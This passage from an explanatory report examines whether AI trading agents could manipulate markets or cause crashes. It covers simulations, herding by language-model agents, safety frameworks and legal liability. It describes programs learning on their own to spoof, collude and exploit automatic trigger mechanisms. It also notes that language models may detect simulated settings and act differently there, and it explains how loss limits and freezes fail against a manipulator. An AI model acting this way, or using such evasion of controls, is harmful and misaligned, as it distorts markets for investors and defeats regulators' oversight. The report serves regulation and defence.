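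These obstacles matter less to a program already trained in a good simulator, or to a large firm with the capital, low fees and fast connections that a manipulator would need.

### Can an AI agent tell the laboratory from the market?

People may behave differently in a laboratory than in the field, but Goldstein argues that AI agents "do not know the difference between the two". Goldstein therefore considers the simulated results "quite credible" as evidence about real markets.

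This is true of a Q-learning program, whose table has no entry for whether it is in an experiment. Given the same inputs, it will choose its actions in the same way in a simulation or a real market.

But a laboratory result can also fail to carry over because the real market is different. The numbers in the table come from the market where the program learned. In Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulations, for example, collusion through price triggers needed a market with very little noise. A program that can't detect the change from the simulation to a real market will also keep using a strategy that no longer works.

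The other traders are usually the weakest part of a simulation. The rebuilt two-value market responded to the robot in the wrong situations, and Nigmatulin and colleagues found that learned market models reacted several times too strongly to new orders. Experiments with people have real traders but small stakes. Students in Veiga and Vorsatz's experiment earned about €16 for a 90-minute session, so they were under much less pressure than a fund manager.

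Goldstein's argument is also weaker for language models. A prompt often describes the setting, so a model may be able to work out that the exchange is simulated. The agents in the MOON scheme might have been less willing to play their roles with real customers' money.

The simulations are most useful as evidence of what a learning method can find when an opportunity exists. Researchers need other evidence to determine how often real markets offer such opportunities and how long they last.

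### Is there a confirmed case?

No regulator or court appears to have publicly confirmed a case of autonomous manipulation in a real market. Coscia, Athena, Eisenberg and Phillips all chose their schemes themselves. In WatersTechnology's *AI expert warns of algo-based market manipulation*, the computer scientist Michael Wellman, who worked on the benchmark experiments with Shearer, expects AI to make intentional manipulation more powerful. The cases so far make such misuse by people easier to imagine than autonomous manipulation.

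The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no AI system has manipulated a real market on its own. Goldstein points out that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. A regulator can see a firm's orders, but the orders of a program that learned to spoof on its own could look exactly like those of one built to spoof.

To tell the two apart, investigators would need the program's reward, the actions its developers gave it and records of how its behaviour changed during training. They would also need the developers' messages, in case somebody noticed the manipulation and let it continue. A firm that keeps only the finished program and its trading results might not be able to work out where the strategy came from.

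## At what level of capability does the risk become serious?

Regulators have no confirmed case to learn from, so they have to judge in advance which programs are dangerous. Their judgment depends on the harm they want to prevent. Distorting the price of a very small company's stock takes less ability than making a steady profit in a busy market, and a crash can happen without any program trying to cause one.

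| Harm | Ability | Capital | Access | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small distortion in a thin market | Learning one's own market impact | Tens of thousands of dollars | An ordinary trading account | One |
| Repeated profit in a liquid market | Learning despite heavy noise and adapting when others react | Often millions of dollars, less for spoofing | Low fees and, for spoofing, a fast connection | One |
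| Joint manipulation | Responding to other programs through prices; planning, if they build a bubble | Enough for each program to affect the price | Long, repeated trading in the same market | At least two |
| Market-wide crisis | Little if agents just react alike, a lot if one causes it deliberately | Billions of dollars in total | Permission to trade without approval | Hundreds in one thin stock, many more across a market |

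The first two rows differ more in capital than in ability. Price impact depends on an order's share of daily volume, so if it takes $100,000 to move a stock that trades $1 million a day, it takes $100 million to move one that trades $1 billion a day by the same percentage. A small investor's program could therefore do damage in the thinly traded stock but have almost no effect in the other.

Joint manipulation depends heavily on which other programs are in the market. Firms that buy the same program from one supplier might skip some of the long training that collusion required in the experiments, because their programs would be compatible from the start.

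### When nobody means to crash the market

In herding, many traders react the same way to the same news, prices or trades. They can crash a market without any of them profiting from the fall, whereas a manipulator profits from having moved the price. Trading records may show heavy selling in both cases, so an investigator would need to check whether the sellers stood to gain from a lower price, such as through a short position.

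*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) models a crisis as a choice between running (selling or withdrawing money) and staying. A crisis occurs if the share of traders who run reaches the system's resilience, θ. Running always pays 0. Staying pays b − c if there is no crisis and −c if there is one, where c is the cost of keeping the investment and b is what it returns if the system survives.

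Each trader has a slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. A trader on the borderline between running and staying doesn't know how many others will run, and treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance of avoiding a crisis is then θ, so staying pays bθ − c on average. This is zero at

θ* = c/b

and a crisis follows whenever resilience is below that level.

AI enters the model in three ways. It gives traders more accurate estimates, which leaves θ* unchanged but makes runs all-or-nothing. It also gives them more information in common, so that calm and panic can each become self-fulfilling. And it makes some of them faster. If humans who try to run succeed only with probability p, while AI traders always succeed and make up a share μ of the market, the threshold becomes

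θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

Suppose c/b is 0.5 and p is 0.6. The threshold is 0.30 without AI traders and 0.40 when they make up half the market, so a system with a resilience of 0.35 would survive without them but fail with them. The AI traders don't have to be better at picking investments, because their speed alone gives everyone more reason to run. These values are only illustrative, and the model shows the direction of the effect much better than its size.

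### How many agents does a crash take?

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, used simulation to produce a numerical estimate. They first tested how three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, managed a holding of 300 shares. Given an unsourced headline that the company was under SEC investigation, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold in 77% of cases. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding.

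The researchers then filled a simulated market with agents that followed these measured decisions. The stock was worth $100, each agent decided once every four minutes, and programmed value traders bought whenever the price was too low. A fake headline reached most of the agents ten minutes into the hour. With DeepSeek's decisions, the price fell by at least 5% in the following share of runs:

| Number of agents | Runs with a crash |
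|---:|---:|
| 100 | 2% |
| 150 | 30% |
| 200 | 92% |
| 300 or more | 100% |

The other two models gave similar results. Without agents, the headline lowered the price by only 0.1%.

200 agents are enough because of the market's rules. The value traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar the price is too low. The agents that receive the headline, 14 in every 15, together sell about 230 shares a second over four minutes. The price has to fall by about $3 before the value traders buy that many. Orders that happen to arrive close together push the price down further, and the impact of each order grows as the price becomes more volatile.

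This was one thinly traded stock, where selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%. By the same arithmetic, about 34,000 agents would have to sell roughly $1 billion of shares within four minutes to hold down the price of a stock 100 times as deep by $5. Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena, so nearly a quarter of those accounts would each need to hold $30,000 of the same stock. A market-wide crisis would require similar selling in many stocks at once, or a fall that forced indebted investors to sell other assets.

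Agents can also deepen a fall that someone else starts. In a simulated crash the size of the one that hit US markets in 2010, the price fell 9.2% without agents and 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents. Luna agents made no difference because they didn't trade on price changes alone.

These agents were herding. After the fake headline, the investors behind 400 agents lost 5.2% of their holdings. Better judgement might have protected them. When Wang and Saxena showed the models two real hoaxes about explosions at the White House and the Pentagon, Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions and usually wrote that the report needed confirmation. Gemini was less reliable. It sold on the White House hoax in 28% of decisions when the text named Barack Obama, but in 96% when the text used "the President", which suggests that the name helped it recognise an old hoax from its training data.

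More speed made things worse. When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four, the 2010-sized crash deepened to 35.9%.

### Could a program cause a crisis deliberately?

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the UK financial system, warned in April 2025 that models might learn that stress events bring opportunities for profit, and then act to make such events more likely.

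Nobody in Danielsson and Uthemann's model gains from causing a crisis, because running pays 0 whether or not one occurs. A program would need something to gain, such as a short position or cash to buy cheap assets afterwards. It would also have to learn that its own trades made a crisis more likely. Crises are rare, so live trading offers very few examples, and a simulator can supply thousands only by making assumptions about how traders panic. The program would also need enough capital to start the run. Of the harms in the table, a crisis is the hardest for a program to cause alone.

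Exploiting an existing herd would be much easier. Wang and Saxena point out that an attacker could sell the stock short before posting the fake headline, and profit without hacking any agent. Someone who sold 10,000 shares short at $100 and bought them back at $95 would gain $50,000 before trading costs. Byrd's program, which chose a trade and the mood of a social media post, might find this scheme by trial and error if its posts reached enough agents. It would need little extra ability, although the crash would be far larger than anything it could cause with its own trades.

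### What officials expect and what firms do now

Official concern has grown since 2024, when Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Committee, warned that "deep trading agents" could collude without detection or amplify shocks (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). In October 2025, Hall told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk yet from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). A year later, he warned again about collusion and volatility, and also about threats to liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

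Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in the speech *Agents of change* that trading firms use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but warned that this "could change quickly". Breeden was most concerned that agents might respond alike to the same triggers, especially if their objectives drifted from the original ones. In November 2026 the Committee also judged that firms still make limited use of agents in the most important financial functions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Committee called for safeguards to develop alongside agents' authority and independence, and noted that harm could arise even if every agent did what its developers intended.

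Most of this official work concerns herding. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) runs Project Logos with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project puts language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market and compares them with managers that follow fixed rules (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). It should help show which conditions make agents buy and sell together, but its stated aims don't include testing whether an agent would learn to distort a price for profit.

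The best recent figures on deployment come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's markets regulator. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 answered the detailed questions about agents. Firms could report more than one kind of use:

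| How firms use agents | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---:|
| To support human decisions | 80% |
| To act within predefined rules | 46% |
| With conditional autonomy, where some actions need human approval | 22% |
| With broad autonomy | 2% |

The last row represents about two firms. At most 9% of firms expected to use agents within the coming year for tasks such as executing trades. These figures are self-reported and cover only the firms that took part. They may also miss some programs like those in the earlier experiments, since a firm might not think of a small reinforcement learning program as an "AI agent".

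Professional traders seem to expect slow change. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that they believe the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships will keep them in work for a while. Traders have an interest in believing this, but their employers' policies support that belief for now. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

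Retail brokers have moved faster. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), the US broker Public began offering trading agents on March 31, 2026, and Robinhood and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase followed by mid-June. In June, seven Democratic members of a US House committee, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), sent the SEC 13 questions about these products and requested answers by July 31. They asked whether the SEC had required limits on positions and order sizes, and whether it had studied the risk of herding and manipulation by agents with similar training. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (2026), a post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai, reported that its author had found no public reply by August 13.

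The firms with the most capital have given their agents little authority, while many small investors have given theirs a lot. For now, this makes herding in small stocks more likely than one powerful agent manipulating a large market.

### Authority can matter as much as ability

Byrd's spoofing experiment isolated the effect of authority. When the same learner could no longer leave orders waiting or cancel them, it earned far less and didn't spoof. Authority also includes how much, how fast and in which markets a program can trade, whether it can publish messages, and whether a person has to approve its orders.

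In a second example, Wang and Saxena kept the 400 agents in their market and the agents' decisions the same, and changed only the controls around them. One control froze all new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without consulting a language model. It cut the average fall after the fake headline from 9.6% to 1.1%. Another capped each agent's position and stopped any agent that lost 3% from trading, which cut the average fall to 3.6%. A rule requiring a second source for the headline prevented the crash, but had no effect when the agents were reacting to prices instead of news.

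What an agent does when it reaches its loss limit can matter more than how strict the limit is. When agents sold their shares after a 3% loss instead of just stopping trading, the first sales pushed other agents past their own limits, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks didn't trigger in any of 300 headline runs. It compares the current price with a five-minute average, and the agents sold over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price.

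Such controls sometimes stop normal trading too. In a calm hour, the freeze interrupted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times.

Loss limits and trading freezes would also work less well against a successful manipulator. A loss limit never stops a program that is making money, and a freeze triggered by sudden falls wouldn't stop a program from slowly pushing a price up. Limits on positions, on a program's share of daily volume and on cancelled orders would be more useful.

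Human approval is the most obvious limit on an AI's authority, and probably the hardest to maintain. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that people can't supervise programs that trade at machine speed, and that firms gain an edge over competitors by removing the human. Breeden also thinks it unrealistic to keep a person in the loop for every action. The FCA's *The Mills Review* adds that as firms and consumers delegate more, the risk shifts from harm within one firm towards harm to the whole system.

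### Do AI safety thresholds cover market manipulation?

Some AI companies publish safety frameworks with capability thresholds. If a model can do a specified dangerous thing, the company promises to add safeguards before releasing it. None of the three leading US developers set a threshold for market manipulation in the frameworks they published in 2025. Anthropic's thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and automated AI research. OpenAI tracked biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself.

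Google DeepMind's framework included "harmful manipulation", and so does the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Both use the term to mean changing what people believe and do, so a model that spread rumours to start a bank run might meet that description, while one that learned to spoof probably wouldn't. The EU code also requires developers to look for other systemic risks, so a developer could decide to test for a threat to the financial system. But the code doesn't name a level of trading ability that would trigger safeguards.

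There is a reasonable case for adding a threshold. Thousands of trading agents may run on a few language models, so one developer can correct a dangerous tendency in all of them at once. A capable model could also design a manipulative strategy for a user who lacked the skill to design one, or write the small program that carries it out. Developers could test for manipulation by putting a model in a simulated market where manipulation is profitable, giving it only a profit goal, and watching what it does. This test would be most useful for schemes that involve language, planning or several agents.

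One argument against a capability threshold is that small programs have already learned to manipulate markets. Byrd's spoofing program stored at most 768 numbers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a level that such a program will never approach. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover a huge number of harmless programs.

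A capability test also does not account for market conditions. A program that is harmless in a deep market can be profitable in a thin one, or become dangerous when other traders start to herd. A model also needs to recognise that a trade would distort a price in order to avoid distorting it, so a developer who removed that ability could end up with a model that does more damage by accident.

A threshold on models is therefore worth having for harms that depend on language models, but it can't be the main protection against small trading programs. For those, rules can apply to the trading itself. The EU's main law on securities trading already requires firms that trade by algorithm to test their programs and to be able to cancel all their orders at once, however simple the algorithm is. Stricter rules could apply when a program exceeds a certain share of a stock's daily volume. A firm could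 split its trading among several programs to stay below the limit, so regulators would have to count all of a firm's programs together, though this would still miss similar programs at separate firms.

### Who is responsible if nobody intended it?

Much of the law on manipulation depends on what the trader intended. The US ban on spoofing covers bids and offers placed with the intent to cancel them before they trade. In Michael Coscia's case, his instructions to a programmer helped prove that intent. When a program learns to spoof, there are no such instructions, because its developers only gave it the goal of making a profit. The table it uses to choose actions contains only numbers that rank one action above another.

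Scopino (2015), in *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts?*, examined the problem that automated trading poses for US futures law, whose rules assume a trader with a guilty state of mind. Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl (2021), in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, argue that self-learning programs make this problem worse. If even the developers can't explain why a program traded as it did, a regulator will struggle to prove intent or to trace the harm to a person's decision, so the threat of punishment deters less.

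The gap varies by law and jurisdiction. Some US rules against fraud and manipulation also cover recklessness, so they could apply to a firm that ignored clear warning signs. EU regulators don't have to prove intent to impose civil penalties for orders that give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, but criminal cases generally require that proof. Lack of intent therefore causes the most difficulty in criminal cases and under US spoofing law.

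One response is to make the firm strictly liable for prohibited distortions, whatever anyone intended. This gives the firm a reason to look for manipulation in its own programs. But without intent as a test, it is harder to tell a distortion from honest trading, because every large order moves the price and honest market makers also cancel many orders. A strict rule with a vague definition could drive market makers away, leaving a thinner market that is easier to manipulate.

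A milder approach is to punish firms for failing to test or supervise a program properly, which avoids having to find an intention inside the program. The UK leans this way by holding individual managers responsible. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that the FCA will apply its existing rules for senior managers to wrongdoing that involves agents, and Global Trading reports that Hall gave heads of trading a similar warning in 2024. However, it is hard to decide what counts as proper testing when simulators react unrealistically to new orders. Firms may also know too little about the software they buy. In the UK survey, only 24% said they understood their third-party AI systems in depth, according to 凤凰网.

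Regulators could also require firms to keep the training records that investigators would need to tell whether a system learned a scheme on its own or was instructed to carry it out. A recogniser such as Byrd's could search those records for signs of spoofing. Firms would object to the cost and to exposing their trading secrets, and the rule would put small developers at a disadvantage.

Danielsson and Uthemann propose that the authorities build their own AI systems, connect them directly to those of financial firms and set up facilities that respond automatically in a crisis. Automatic support might stop a run that develops in minutes. But if the trigger were predictable, a trading program could learn to push prices to that point and then sell to the authorities, much as other programs learned to exploit trend-followers.

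When agents trade on behalf of customers, the firm may not be the right target. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that technology companies could come under UK financial regulation if their agents make investment decisions for consumers. In the United States, Foster and Sherman asked the SEC what liability AI developers bear and whether using an outside agent reduces the broker's duties. Finder reports that Robinhood says it doesn't control, supervise or audit the agents that customers connect. If such an agent manipulated a stock, the customer could say they had only asked for a profit, and the developer could say it had never seen the account.
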